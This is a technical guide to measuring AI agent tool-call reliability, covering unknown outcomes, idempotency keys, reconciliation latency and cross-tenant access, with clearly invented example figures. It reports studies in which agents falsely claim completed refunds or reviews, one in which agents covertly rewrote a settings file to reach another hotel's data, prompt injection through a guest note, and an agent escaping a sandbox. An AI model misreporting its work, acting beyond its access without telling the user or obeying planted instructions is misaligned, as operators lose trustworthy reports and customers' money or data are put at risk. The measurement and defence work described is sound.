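|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Counted as failures | 98.75% | 1.25% | – | 290 |
| Counted as successes | 99.06% | 0.94% | – | −10 |
| Reported separately, at first | 98.75% | 0.94% | 0.31% | 290 |
| Reported separately, after the evidence came in | 99.00% | 0.98% | 0.02% | 50 |

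The success rate barely changes, which is probably why many teams don't bother with a third category, but the last column changes a lot. If the 300 count as failures, the operator has 290 unexplained refunds. Most are ordinary refunds whose reply got lost, but the 35 duplicates and the 15 refunds with no decision on file are mixed in with them. If the 300 count as successes, the payment company appears to have paid ten refunds too few, so the operator would look for ten missing refunds and could easily overlook the 50 extra ones.

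People also act on these labels. If staff repaid every refund marked as failed, 240 customers would get their $60 refunds twice, at an extra cost of $14,400. If staff closed every case marked as successful, at least 40 customers would never be paid.

Recording an unknown original as failed also distorts the replay figures, because some correct refusals of repeats then look like false denials.

Operators usually have to create the third category themselves. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (Mehan, 2026) examined the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol. A tool's result can carry an error marker, but the protocol has no standard field for whether the action may have taken effect or whether it is safe to repeat. Mehan also provoked 21 failures on ten public tool servers. None of the results contained that information, even in the message text, and three had no error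 marker. These were harmless failures, such as calls to tools that don't exist, so servers might describe a real timeout better.

### LIMBO

Li built a benchmark called LIMBO to find out what agents do when they can't tell whether an action happened. It simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. In each episode, an agent gets an ordinary office task, such as charging three customers and then emailing the finance team. LIMBO can disrupt one of the agent's calls with any of twelve kinds of fault. The study covered 25,930 episodes with nine models, some running inside existing agent programs such as GitHub's Copilot.

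Software grades each episode against a ledger that the agent cannot see, which records what the services actually did. Charging a customer twice counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds one of the charges.

The timeouts are identical whether or not the service acted. In matched pairs of episodes, where the service acted in one but not the other, the agent took the same first step after the timeout in 87% of pairs. Two runs of the same episode agreed in 82%, so the agents had apparently found no hidden clue to whether the service had acted.

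These are the results for the six strongest models:

| Fault | What the agent saw | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---:|
| The service acted and the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The service acted but returned an error | Error 500 | 8% |
| The request was in flight and ran 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

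Before retrying after a timeout, these models nearly always checked whether the action had already happened. This check finds an action that has already happened, but if the first request is still in flight, the check finds nothing, the agent sends a second request, and both take effect.

Better models therefore help with only some faults. In Li's analysis, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates for faults that a lookup can settle. For requests in flight and double deliveries, the model accounted for 8% and the tool's own rules, such as whether it accepts idempotency keys, accounted for 81%.

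These rates cover only episodes with a fault, so they are far higher than an operator would see across all calls. But they may understate how often duplicates follow a fault in a live product. Every task ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once, which customers who want a refund don't usually add. When Li removed that sentence for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a lookup can settle, and from 58% to 71% for requests in flight.

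### Why checking first cannot guarantee a single refund

Li also proves that more care would not have solved the problem of late requests. Suppose the payment company doesn't accept idempotency keys, and a refund request times out at noon. However often the agent checks for the refund and however long it waits, it can't tell from what it sees whether the request will never run or is just slow.

1. If the request is dead, the customer gets her money only if the agent sends the refund again. An agent that always finishes the job must do this by some time, say 12:10.
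2. Suppose the request is actually slow and will run at 12:11. Until then, every lookup finds no refund, just as it would if the request were dead.
3. The agent has the same information either way, so it makes the same choice and sends the refund again by 12:10.
4. At 12:11 the slow request runs too, and the customer gets $120.

Waiting longer doesn't help, because however long the agent waits, the original action could run a minute later. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because the agent would make each choice with the same probability whether or not that action runs.

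An agent can avoid a duplicate by not guaranteeing that it will finish the task. In LIMBO, agents that never sent a late request again caused duplicates in only 1% of 84 episodes. But if the original request never goes through, somebody else has to pay the customer.

Waiting works if the operator knows the longest time a request can stay in flight. When every late request ran after 90 seconds, a rule that waited two minutes before checking produced exactly one effect in 99% of episodes. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even a one-hour wait produced exactly one effect in only 84% of episodes, and the average episode took about 50 minutes. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

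Agents that chose their own wait also misjudged it. All 123 that waited at least a minute before resending a late request caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a search that takes a few minutes to show new entries. They waited out that delay starting from the error, but it starts only when the late request runs.

A slow search can lead to more duplicates than no search. When a fault occurred but the service had still acted, agents using the strongest models duplicated 31% of writes that they could check only through a delayed search, compared with 13% of writes that they had no way to check. With no search available, the agents asked a human operator in 87% of cases. One remedy is to let a lookup return true, false or unknown, as the checker in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* does, so that an empty search result need not count as proof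 that the action didn't happen.

An authorization layer can make this worse through the messages it sends. Li tested a guard that told the agent it would check before allowing any identical retry. After late requests, GPT-6 Sol's requests for human help fell from 12% to 3% of episodes, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The guard's check also couldn't detect requests in flight. Telling the agent only that the outcome was unknown would have been safer.

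### Why idempotency keys can

With an idempotency key, the agent no longer has to find out what happened before it acts. The proof has two halves:

- **At most one refund.** The original request, every resend and any copy made by the network carry the same key, and the service carries out each key only once.
- **At least one refund.** The agent keeps resending until the service confirms the refund.

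Together these give exactly one refund, whether the first request has failed, is slow or has already completed. For a batch, the service must also be able to resume where it stopped.

Li then changed the simulated services so that every write accepted a key. Across four models, the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%, and from 61% to 9% for requests in flight. The agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without any change to the model or its instructions. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it later.

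Real services don't always meet the conditions of the proof. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models on 12 tasks in which the reply got lost after the service had acted. With plain retries, 53% of trials ended in a duplicate. When the software attached a key to every write, 45% still did, because only three of the 12 tasks used a service that honoured keys. Those three tasks had no duplicates.

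Resending a request to Stripe's older interface may also never produce a confirmation, because the interface repeats a saved error. The outcome then stays unknown until the operator finds other evidence.

Relying on a tool's description of itself is also risky. The Model Context Protocol lets a server mark a tool as idempotent, meaning that repeating a call has no further effect. A blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026) gives "safe to retry on failure" as an example of how software might use the mark, but it also warns against trusting marks from untrusted servers.

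Even an accurate mark doesn't make every retry safe. Setting the same delivery address twice in a row is harmless, but a delayed request can undo a newer change. Suppose the agent sets an address, gets a timeout and sets it again. The customer then asks for a different address, and the agent updates it. If the first request runs after that, it restores the old address.

Li (2026), in *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools*, tested this kind of conflict on a database that had carried out the original write without its reply ever arriving. Three rules each faced the same nine workflows:

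| Rule | Finished correctly | Finished with the wrong data | Left incomplete |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Continue if the write is repeatable | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Continue only if a late repeat can't undo newer work | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Wait for the original reply | 0 | 0 | 9 |

A report that counts only successes and failures would give the first two rules the same score, six out of nine. But only the first rule corrupted data, and it reported the work as finished. The second left three cases open for somebody to resolve.

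### The unknown rate and the key share

The *unknown rate* is the share of admitted calls whose outcome is unknown when the software stops trying:

unknown rate = calls with an unknown outcome ÷ admitted calls = 300 ÷ 95,700 = 0.31%

The operator should report the rate of unresolved outcomes next to the duplicate rate, because a team can lower either one by raising the other. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna caused no duplicates under either of two descriptions of a spare key. However, it recovered safely in 39 of 40 decisions under one description and in only 22 of 40 under the other, where it left the remaining 18 unresolved.

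The rate is more useful when the operator splits it by fault. At first, this can only mean the fault as the software saw it, since the real one is hidden:

| What the software saw (invented month) | Unknown at first | Later proved done | Later proved not done | Still open |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Timeout | 210 | 180 | 20 | 10 |
| Server error | 60 | 40 | 14 | 6 |
| Its own crash after admission | 30 | 20 | 6 | 4 |
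| **Total** | **300** | **240** | **40** | **20** |

Of the 200 timeouts that the operator has settled, the refund had been paid in 180. An agent that treated every timeout as a failure would have been wrong in 90% of these cases. The operator still can't assume that the next timeout was a success, because the other 20 customers got no refund.

Reporting the unknown rate separately for each tool matters just as much. Suppose the same agent also sent 5,000 emails, and 300 of those had an unknown outcome (these numbers are also invented). The combined unknown rate would be 0.6%, which looks harmless, but the rate for email alone would be 6%.

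The *key share* measures how many writes have protection before anything goes wrong:

key share = writes whose first attempt carried a key that the service honours ÷ all admitted writes

The key has to be sent with the first attempt because a key added on the retry can't stop the original request from running. The service also has to honour the key. Sah and colleagues' software sent one with every write, but most of the services ignored it. An operator can test for this by sending the same request twice with the same key in the service's test environment and counting the effects.

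If every refund in the invented month had such a key and no email did, the key share would be 95,700 ÷ 100,700, or 95%. The unprotected 5% would all be emails, which also have the highest rate of unknown outcomes. So the email tool is the first to fix, either by switching providers or by having the agent ask a person after a timeout.

### False reports of completion

An agent makes a *false report of completion* when it tells someone an action is done but its evidence doesn't support that. The definition in *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behaviour, covers cases where a tool returned a failure, a partial result or an unknown outcome. By that standard, "your refund has gone through" is a false report if the agent has seen only a timeout, even if the money arrives later.

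The LIMBO agents reported completion in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate. They could also list any operations they weren't sure about, but in 80% of the episodes with a duplicate they reported completion and listed none. After a double delivery, an agent had seen only a success message, so these reports don't show that the agents were dishonest. Either way, an operator who read the report wouldn't know to check for a duplicate.

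Agents also report success when the work didn't happen. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with models from late 2025 and early 2026. In 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail ones, the agent's last message described an action that had never taken place, such as a refund to the customer's card. In telecom tasks the figure was 3%. Customers usually can't check for a refund until days later, but the simulated telecom customers could check the result themselves. This may explain the difference, though telecom was the only domain where they could.

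Leaving out a failure misleads people too. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files. In the runs where an agent hadn't opened every file, 53% of the reports claimed a complete review and another 27% didn't mention the unopened files.

These percentages aren't comparable, because each has a different denominator: episodes with a duplicate, failed tasks and incomplete reviews. An operator should choose the denominator deliberately. Suppose that when the agent wrote its last message, it had evidence of failure for 900 refunds and no evidence either way for 300:

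| Evidence when the agent reported (invented month) | Refunds | Reported as done | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failed | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Unknown | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| **Total** | **1,200** | **255** | **21%** |

The 21% measures how the agent behaves when a refund hasn't been confirmed. A customer who is told that her refund is done would want to know what share of such messages are about refunds that haven't been confirmed. If the agent also correctly reported all 94,500 confirmed refunds, that share is 255 ÷ 94,755, or 0.27%.

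Keeping the two rows separate shows what to repair. This agent usually admits a failure but treats silence from the payment company as success. Only 60 of the 300 refunds remain unconfirmed, so at least 150 of its 210 unsupported messages happened to be true. An operator who counted only the false messages would find at most 60 in that row and underestimate how often the agent guesses.

Using another language model to find false reports doesn't work well. Advani gave five models the conversations and asked whether the agent had completed the task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, largely because they treated confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word patterns scored 0.83 on tasks left out of its training data.

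A company with a good action log can do better than either by comparing each message with the outcome recorded when the message was sent. It can also prevent many false reports by having ordinary software write the sentence about the refund. If the recorded outcome is unknown, the customer would read that the shop has requested her refund and is waiting for the payment company to confirm it.

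## How long do unknown outcomes stay open?

Of the invented month's 300 unknown outcomes, evidence later settled 280, and 20 are still open. Those counts would be the same if every settled case had taken ten minutes or three weeks, though the customers would notice the difference. *Reconciliation latency* measures it:

reconciliation latency = time when evidence settled the outcome − time when the outcome became unknown

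### When the clock starts and stops

An unknown outcome's open time starts when the software stops waiting for a reply. For a refund sent at noon with a 30-second timeout, that is 12:00:30. If the software crashes, it can't log the moment it stopped, so the best substitute is the time the request was admitted. If the crash happened at 2 a.m. and an engineer opened a ticket at 9 a.m., counting from the ticket would leave out seven hours.

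An unknown outcome stays open until there is evidence of what happened, such as a refund number from the payment company or proof that the refund didn't happen and no longer can. Closing the ticket doesn't count as evidence, because if it did, the easiest way to shorten the measured time would be to close tickets.

An empty lookup usually isn't evidence either, because the refund may still appear later. Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Reconciliation Break Real?*, works out when the absence of a payment does become evidence. Adapted to refunds, the rule is:

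earliest time to conclude "not done" = time sent + longest time in flight + longest delay before a refund appears in the list

Suppose a request can stay in flight for one hour and the payment company's list can be two hours behind (both figures are invented). Nobody can then conclude before 3 p.m. that the noon refund didn't happen. An operator who ruled it out at 1 p.m. would be guessing, even if they were right. But if the refund appears in the list at 12:10, the case is settled then. Cases where the refund went out can therefore have much shorter latencies than cases where it didn't, so it makes sense to report the two groups separately.

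The wait should also start when the software sends the request. In Sharma's simulation, some reconciliation programs started a fixed timer when the company's own ledger reported a payment, so a late report delayed the decision even if the bank was on time. Counting from the payment instead cut the 99th percentile of the delay from 446 to 224 units of simulated time. Both methods were set to never wrongly report a payment as missing.

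Querying more often doesn't help if there is no outcome yet. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) simulated a shop that had to decide whether to ship goods while a payment was pending. In one case the payment settled 300 seconds into the simulation, so even a fully reliable query at 121 seconds could only return "unknown". A program that waited for a final answer before doing anything irreversible made the right choice in 85.4% of runs and lost an average of $31 per run. One that shipped at the first sign of payment was right in 65.7% of runs and lost an average of $164.

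The operator can sometimes end the wait by cancelling the original request at the remote service. In *AID-Guard* (2026), Tong, Dai and Guo did this with 30 payments in Stripe's test mode. Stripe cancelled each payment, rejected a later attempt to confirm it, and then accepted one replacement. Cancelling a retry in the operator's own software would not have been enough, because the first request might already have been sent.

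### Why the median of settled cases flatters the system

Suppose the median latency of the 280 settled refunds is 90 minutes. Including the 20 open cases raises the median, the time by which half of all 300 had settled, to perhaps two hours. That difference is small, but the settled-only median can also fall when fewer cases settle. If the operator had abandoned every case still open after one day, only the 228 quickest would have settled. Their median might be one hour and their maximum would be under a day, while the number of open cases would have grown from 20 to 72.

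A recovery time based only on settled outcomes can leave out many unresolved ones. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed and restarted an agent's software and reported a median recovery time of 1.09 seconds on Windows. All 138 recoveries in that test succeeded. In a separate test, where the software failed to save evidence of the action, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. Those 75 can't affect the median because it covers only successful recoveries. Xu also found that preventing duplicates doesn't settle outcomes. With the reconciliation step switched off, the software caused no duplicates after a crash, but all 100 outcomes stayed unknown.

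*Survival curves* solve this problem by counting each open case for as long as it has been observed. Researchers usually draw them with the Kaplan–Meier method, which is common in medical research, where a study may end while some patients are still in remission. *Too much information* (2022) applies the method to computer programs that were stopped before finishing. If a program was still running after an hour, its full running time is unknown but must be more than an hour. Similarly, the total time a refund will stay open is unknown but must be at least as long as it has been open so far. Statisticians call such cases *censored*.

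The formula multiplies the shares of cases that stayed open at each step:

share still open after time *t* = product of (1 − *d* ÷ *n*) over every time up to *t* at which a case settled

Here *d* is the number of cases that settled at that time, and *n* is the number still open and under observation just before it. The table groups the times into rows and, to keep the arithmetic simple, drops each open case at the end of its row:

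| Time since the outcome became unknown (invented month) | Open at start of row | Settled in row | Still open at month-end, with this age | Estimated share open at end of row |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Up to 1 day | 300 | 228 | 4 | 24.0% |
| 1–3 days | 68 | 23 | 4 | 15.9% |
| 3–7 days | 41 | 18 | 5 | 8.9% |
| 7–14 days | 18 | 8 | 4 | 5.0% |
| 14–30 days | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2.5% |
| **Total** | | **280** | **20** | |

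After one day, 72 of the 300 cases (24%) were still open. Four of those are less than a day old, so they can't show what happened on the second day and are excluded. Of the other 68 cases, 45 (66%) were still open after three days. Multiplying 24% by 66% gives an estimated 15.9% of all cases still open after three days.

The open cases matter most for the slow end of the curve. Among settled cases alone, 3.9% took more than a week, compared with 8.9% on the curve. An operator who ignored the open cases would report that 95% settle within a week, but the better estimate is two weeks. Counting all 20 open cases as longer than a week would overstate the share of slow cases, because 13 of them haven't been open that long and some will probably settle soon. The 2.5% in the last row is rough because it is based on only six cases.

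The method assumes that the reason a case drops out is unrelated to how long it would have taken. *Effect of right censoring bias on survival analysis* (2020) lists this assumption and a second one, that cases starting late in the study behave like those starting early. Stopping observation of a refund at the end of the month fits the first assumption, but stopping because staff gave up and closed the ticket does not, since the hardest cases are the most likely to end that way. Those cases should still be timed as open. If the payment company slowed down in the last week, the second assumption would fail and the curve would underestimate how long the newest cases take.

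### Backlog, arrivals and time open

The number of open cases depends on how fast they arrive and how long they last. This relation is known in queueing theory as Little's law:

average backlog = new cases per day × average days open = 10 × 2 = 20

The average of two days is much longer than the median of two hours because a few cases take weeks. Those few cases make up most of the backlog.

The same backlog of 20 could come from one new case a day that stays open for 20 days, so an operator needs the arrival rate to interpret the backlog. If timeouts doubled to 20 a day and reconciliation was as fast as before, the backlog would rise to 40, and the engineers should look at the network or the payment company. If arrivals stayed at ten a day and the backlog rose to 40, cases would be staying open twice as long. The formula describes long-run averages, so it can be quite inaccurate in a week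 when the backlog is growing quickly.

Cases also stay open because nobody takes the right next step, which may be to wait, look again, resend or ask a person. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models on simulated tasks with uncertain outcomes. When software recommended the next step, the models finished 30 of 58 tasks with evidence that the work was complete. They finished 9 when they had the evidence but no recommendation. In a separate test without language models, an elaborate planner and three simpler methods each finished 28 of 37 tasks. Fixed rules are probably good enough for most teams to start with.

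### What to report next to the latency

The **age of the oldest open case** is 26 days in the invented month. It shows quickly whether somebody has forgotten a customer, but it depends on a single case. The number of cases open for more than a week, seven in this example, is steadier.

**Money or quota held.** Like *Agenra*, *KedgeFlow* keeps counting an action with an unknown outcome against its limit. Tong and colleagues release the quota only when the action is proven to have had no effect and late delivery is blocked. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) applies a similar rule and allows a reservation to be held forever, which can stall work but doesn't make the system unsafe. At $60 each, the 20 open refunds hold $1,200. If they all belonged to one shop with a $3,000 refund limit, 40% of the limit would be unavailable to other customers.

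An operator can shorten the latency by settling cases without enough evidence, so the report needs a count of settled cases that later evidence contradicted. When such a case reopens, its latency should be measured from the original start.

A second count should cover conclusions reached too early, whether or not they were right. Sharma shows that a simple database query can find these by comparing the time of each decision with the earliest time the rule allowed, which requires no record of what really happened. In Sharma's test, a standard matching job in Apache Flink, a stream-processing program, reported payments as missing too early in about 15% to 20% of cases.

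Keeping the two counts separate shows what to fix. In another of Sharma's tests, the simulated bank and ledger began to take longer than their stated limits. Four reconciliation programs then wrongly reported between 18% and 23% of settled payments as missing, but they decided before the rule allowed in at most about 1% of cases. The rule's time limits needed fixing because they were now too short.

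Once the payment company has deleted a request's idempotency key, resending the request is no longer safe, so the operator has to find other evidence of the outcome.

Key lifetimes vary a lot. Mangopay keeps keys for 24 hours, Adyen guarantees at least seven days, and TrueLayer's *Add idempotency to your payments requests* gives 30. The same 20 open refunds would look very different at each company:

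| Key lifetime | Open cases past it (invented month) | Share of open cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| 24 hours | 16 | 80% |
| 7 days | 7 | 35% |
| 30 days | 0 | 0% |

The survival curve also gives estimates for all unknown outcomes, including those already settled. About 24% stay open longer than a 24-hour key lasts, and about 9% longer than a seven-day key. A key's lifetime starts at the first request or when the key is created, so a case close to the limit should count as past it.

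Software that resends automatically can also miss the limit after a long outage. In *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), Sharma calculates the longest possible gap between a payment system's first and second attempts. The gap consists mainly of the time since the system last saved its progress, the outage, the restart and the time to clear the queue. In one example, a 45-minute outage causes a gap of about an hour and a half, which is safe if the key lasts 24 hours but not if it lasts 30 minutes.

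Sharma tested the calculation by killing a real process and restarting it, with a local stand-in for the payment company. In all six runs where the gap was longer than the key's lifetime, the customer paid twice. When the stand-in kept keys indefinitely, the same six scenarios produced one charge each. Simulated outages of up to five minutes revealed only 15% of these timing faults, and it took outages of up to 12 hours to reveal them all.

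### *Permission to Retry*

The latency also depends on what the software does when it restarts with an unknown outcome. In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) compared four restart policies on two workflow hosts, LangGraph and Temporal, which save a task's progress so that it can resume after a crash. Every test involved one approved refund, and in some tests the permission to issue refunds disappeared before the software resumed.

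They wrote 14 sequences of events, such as a lost acknowledgement, a crash before the result was saved, or a refund that went through after a lookup had found nothing. Each sequence ran with three kinds of remote service. One recognised repeated keys for a limited time, one allowed lookups but didn't prevent duplicates, and one offered neither. That makes 42 histories for each policy on each host, and 336 in total.

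The policies differed in how they handled an interrupted refund:

- **Cached retry** relies on the old approval and sends the refund again with a new key.
- **Revalidate, then retry** first checks that the permission is still valid, then sends the refund with a new key. If the permission has gone, it leaves the outcome unknown.
- **Stable-key retry** sends the refund again with the original key.
- **Ledger reconciliation** never resends. It looks for the earlier refund, settles the case if it finds confirmation and otherwise leaves it unknown.

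The results were identical on both hosts:

| Policy | Histories passed, of 42 | Reported successes | Checked completions | Denied | Unknown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cached retry | 30 | 27 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Revalidate, then retry | 36 | 21 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Stable-key retry | 31 | 27 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| Ledger reconciliation | 42 | 21 | 21 | 15 | 6 |

A checked completion is a reported success that also followed the study's rules, according to a record hidden from the software. Cached retry reported 27 successes, but 12 of them involved more than one refund. Checking the permission first still left six duplicates, because a valid permission doesn't show whether the first refund went out. Stable-key retry issued too many refunds in nine histories, where the service ignored keys or had forgotten them. In six histories, it resent a refund without current permission, and some histories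 had both faults.

Ledger reconciliation passed all 42 histories because leaving an outcome unknown counts as a pass if there is no evidence to settle it. In three of its six unknown cases, the software couldn't query the service and had received no confirmation. In the other three, one with each kind of service, the refund was still in progress when the software had to decide, so a lookup that found no refund couldn't rule one out. Any definite answer in these six cases would have been a guess. The two policies that left no outcomes unknown had the most failures, even though having no unknowns would look better on a dashboard.

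A later lookup could probably have settled two of the six cases. The other four involved the service that doesn't allow lookups, so the operator would need evidence from elsewhere, such as a bank statement. Even with that service, the software could finish safely if it had saved the confirmation before the interruption, so saving each reply as soon as it arrives is an easy way to prevent some long-lasting unknowns.

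Marla and Bhatnagar scripted every history and used one synthetic refund, without a language model or real payment company. They also wrote the policies, the simulated services and the checker. The software on both hosts shared the same logic, so the matching results are not surprising. Their rule that every resend needs current permission is stricter than some systems require, which counts against stable-key retry. They chose the sequences to cover difficult cases, so the six unknowns don't mean that 14% of real refunds would stay unknown. They did not measure how long a case would stay open.

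### Permission to look up a result should last longer

Suppose the agent sends a refund at noon and gets no reply. At 12:05, the shop suspects an attack and revokes the agent's permission to issue refunds. The revocation stops new refunds but can't recall one that the payment company already has. If the revocation also blocks refund status lookups, the shop can't find out whether the suspicious refund was paid, so the case stays open.

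Marla and Bhatnagar therefore treat looking up a result as a separate permission, which stays valid after the permission to act ends. A lookup doesn't move money, and in *KedgeFlow* it neither resends the action nor restores the right to perform it. The lookup permission can be read-only, limited to the refund in question, and valid until evidence establishes the outcome. Permission to read all refunds would expose other customers' data for no benefit.

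The lookup also has to go to the right company. The system that Waghmare and Sufi tested records which supplier may have acted, so the software doesn't go to a different one after a restart. A service can limit lookups even if the operator doesn't. Mangopay lets a client retrieve the original response by its idempotency key for only 24 hours. After that, the operator has to search by something else, such as the order number, which works only if the log contains it.

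## How are attempts to reach another customer's data measured?

A single wrong order number can lead the refund agent to another shop's customer. A *cross-tenant attempt* is a call whose verified tenant differs from the tenant that owns the target:

cross-tenant attempt: tenant of the authenticated session ≠ owner of the target in the data store

The layer refused 50 such attempts in the invented month.

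### Why neither tenant may come from the model

If the model supplies either value, the check may only compare one thing the model wrote with another. Suppose an email tricks the agent into refunding an order at shop B. If the refund tool has a "shop" field, the model can write B there too, and the two values match.

Checking a value supplied by the model against the user's access rights helps only partly. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) tested hotel software in which a tool took a hotel number from the agent and checked that the user had access to that hotel. The user had access to three hotels but was working in one. In 41 trials, the user's message asked for another hotel's figures for a "cross-property comparison". Agents called the tool for the other hotel in 26 trials, and the server returned the data every time. The other 15 trials used three GPT-5.6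 models, which declined every time.

The user did have rights to the other hotel, so whether those 26 calls were crossings depends on what "verified tenant" means. The refund agent has the same problem when an owner has three shops. The owner should choose the active shop outside the conversation, for instance from a menu, and the log should record that choice, because otherwise a refund at the wrong shop looks correct.

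Baig and colleagues then removed the hotel number from the tool, and no call for another hotel got through in 56 trials. But in 12 of those trials, the agent used its command-line access to change the hotel in a settings file without telling the user. The company's live system keeps this setting in a digitally signed token, which an agent can't rewrite without the signing key.

The server also has to check which service a token was issued for. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) describes a flaw in the official TypeScript toolkit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) that let servers accept tokens issued for other services.

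The target's owner should come from a field that the system sets when it stores the record. This field may be empty. Baig and colleagues found that more than three quarters of the rows in one busy table had no tenant. A call on such a record can't be classed as a match or a mismatch, so the layer should refuse it and count it as "owner unknown".

### Four causes of the same refusal

The log line "order belongs to another tenant" can have at least four causes. An invented review of the 50 refusals might sort them like this:

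| Cause | What the records show | Refused (invented month) |
|---|---|---:|
| Mistaken identifier | The number is a digit or two away from one of the customer's own orders | 27 |
| Session or cache fault | The tenant at sign-in differs from the tenant the layer used, and the cases cluster on one server | 14 |
| Planted instructions | The number first appears in an email or document that the agent read | 3 |
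| Deliberate probing | One account supplies a series of numbers in its own messages | 6 |
| **Total** | | **50** |

To sort these attempts, the reviewer needs the tenant at sign-in, the account, the server and connection, the software release, and the place where the order number first appeared in the conversation. "Unknown" should be an option, because a prober who tries one number a day looks like a customer who mistypes order numbers.

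The 14 session faults are false denials. A customer of shop A asked for a refund on her own lamp, but the software had mixed up two sessions and labelled the call as shop B's. The layer correctly detected a mismatch and refused the call. These cases are also the most urgent, because the same fault can let a wrong call through if the session and the order details both come from shop B and therefore match.

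The number of attempts caused by planted instructions depends heavily on the model. Baig and colleagues hid an instruction in a hotel guest's note. When the tool accepted a hotel number, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the instruction in 9 of 18 trials, while GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models never did. When the instruction was in the user's message and looked like a system directive, GPT-5.4 mini followed it in all 18 of its trials. Changing the model could therefore sharply increase the number of refused attempts or reduce it to zero, even if the attackers did nothing new.

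### What to count

**Refused attempts can be counted per tenant pair and tool.** A pair consists of the shop whose session made the call and the shop that owns the target. All 50 invented refusals involve the refund tool. Counting by pair makes the three attempts from planted instructions stand out, because all three went from one shop to the same other shop. The six probes hit six different shops, so they stand out only when refusals are counted by calling account. The session faults stand out only when refusals are counted by server. Large shops will also appear often by chance, since a shop with a third of all orders will receive about a third of random typing errors.

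**Successful crossings** are calls that ran although the customer's real tenant didn't own the target. To find them, the operator compares the customer's tenant at sign-in with the tenant that owns each refunded order. The operator can't rely on the tenant that the layer used, because that value may have been wrong. In the invented month, the operator finds two such refunds, both caused by the same session fault. Both are among the 94,740 refunds that looked finished and accounted for.

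**Output delivered to people without the right to see it** needs its own count because refusing a refund doesn't undo an earlier lookup. In four of the 50 invented cases, the agent had already included the other shop's order details in a reply. The two successful crossings also led to such replies, for a total of six.

A call can also pass the tenant check and still deliver data to the wrong person. KIberblick describes another flaw, which sent one client's responses to a different client. The MCP project published a warning about it on 20 October 2026. Installing the update doesn't fix the flaw unless developers also change their own code.

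Okta, which sells identity software, gives an example within a single company. A finance chief's agent answers a question in a shared chat channel, and a junior analyst there learns the chief executive's salary. The agent had the right to read the file containing the salary, but the analyst did not. To count such cases, the operator needs a log of everyone who received the output and has to check whether each person had the right to see the data in it.

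**Time to discovery.** This runs from the first successful crossing until somebody recognises it:

time to discovery = time of recognition − time of first crossing

If the two invented refunds went out on the 6th and an engineer found them on the 15th, the detection delay is nine days. Refused attempts don't belong in the average delay, because the layer detects them immediately and including them would pull the average towards zero.

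### Asana's exposure in 2025

Asana, which makes software for managing work, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 to let customers use their Asana data from AI apps. On 4 June it found a bug that, it told customers, "could have potentially exposed certain information from your Asana domain" to other users of the server (quoted in UpGuard, 2025). The information included projects, teams and tasks. Asana had not suffered an outside attack.

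| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since launch |
|---|---|---:|
| 1 May | Asana launches the server | 0 |
| 4 June | Asana finds the bug | 34 |
| 5 June | Asana takes the server offline | 35 |
| 16 June | Asana notifies customers | 46 |
| 17 June | The server is back online | 47 |

UpGuard thinks the bug was part of the first release, so discovery took up to 34 days. The delay could be shorter, because Asana said only that data may have been exposed and didn't date the first time one customer's data reached another. Customers heard about it 12 days after the discovery. According to IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of the status page, the public notice said only that the server was "undergoing maintenance".

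Asana said around 1,000 accounts were affected, according to *asana bug in ai feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article. More than 130,000 companies use Asana, so the share was below 1%. But SANS's *NewsBites* notes that customers had to opt in to the MCP server, so the share among customers who used it must have been higher. The count of accounts also doesn't show how many times one customer's data reached another. Asana asked customers to search their own logs for other organisations' data, and those logs could help show what data was exposed.

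According to Lyons in The Register, Asana's incident report contained no details of the coding error, so outsiders can't tell whether the fault was in a session or a cache, or was a missing filter.

Other leaks were discovered much faster. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026) describes a fault in shared connections that exposed names, billing addresses and partial card numbers to other users for nine hours. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that an outside researcher's AI agent first got into an internal sales tool at the software company WorkOS on 25 October 2026, and that the company noticed on 30 October. Staff saw an unusual number of queries after the agent began to download records in bulk. This wasn't a case of one customer reaching another's data, and a crossing that exposes one order at a time would not cause such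 a spike.

### Crossings that cause no refusal

An authorization layer refuses only the attempts to reach another customer's data that it detects, so the number of refusals can't show how many it missed. It can miss attempts made with stolen session tokens. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) reports that in 2026 an attacker used a flaw in the MCP server of the German web host Mittwald to read customers' session tokens and compromised 56 customer projects. When an attacker presents a customer's own token, the verified tenant matches the owner of the data, so a tenant check allows the call and the log attributes it to the victim.

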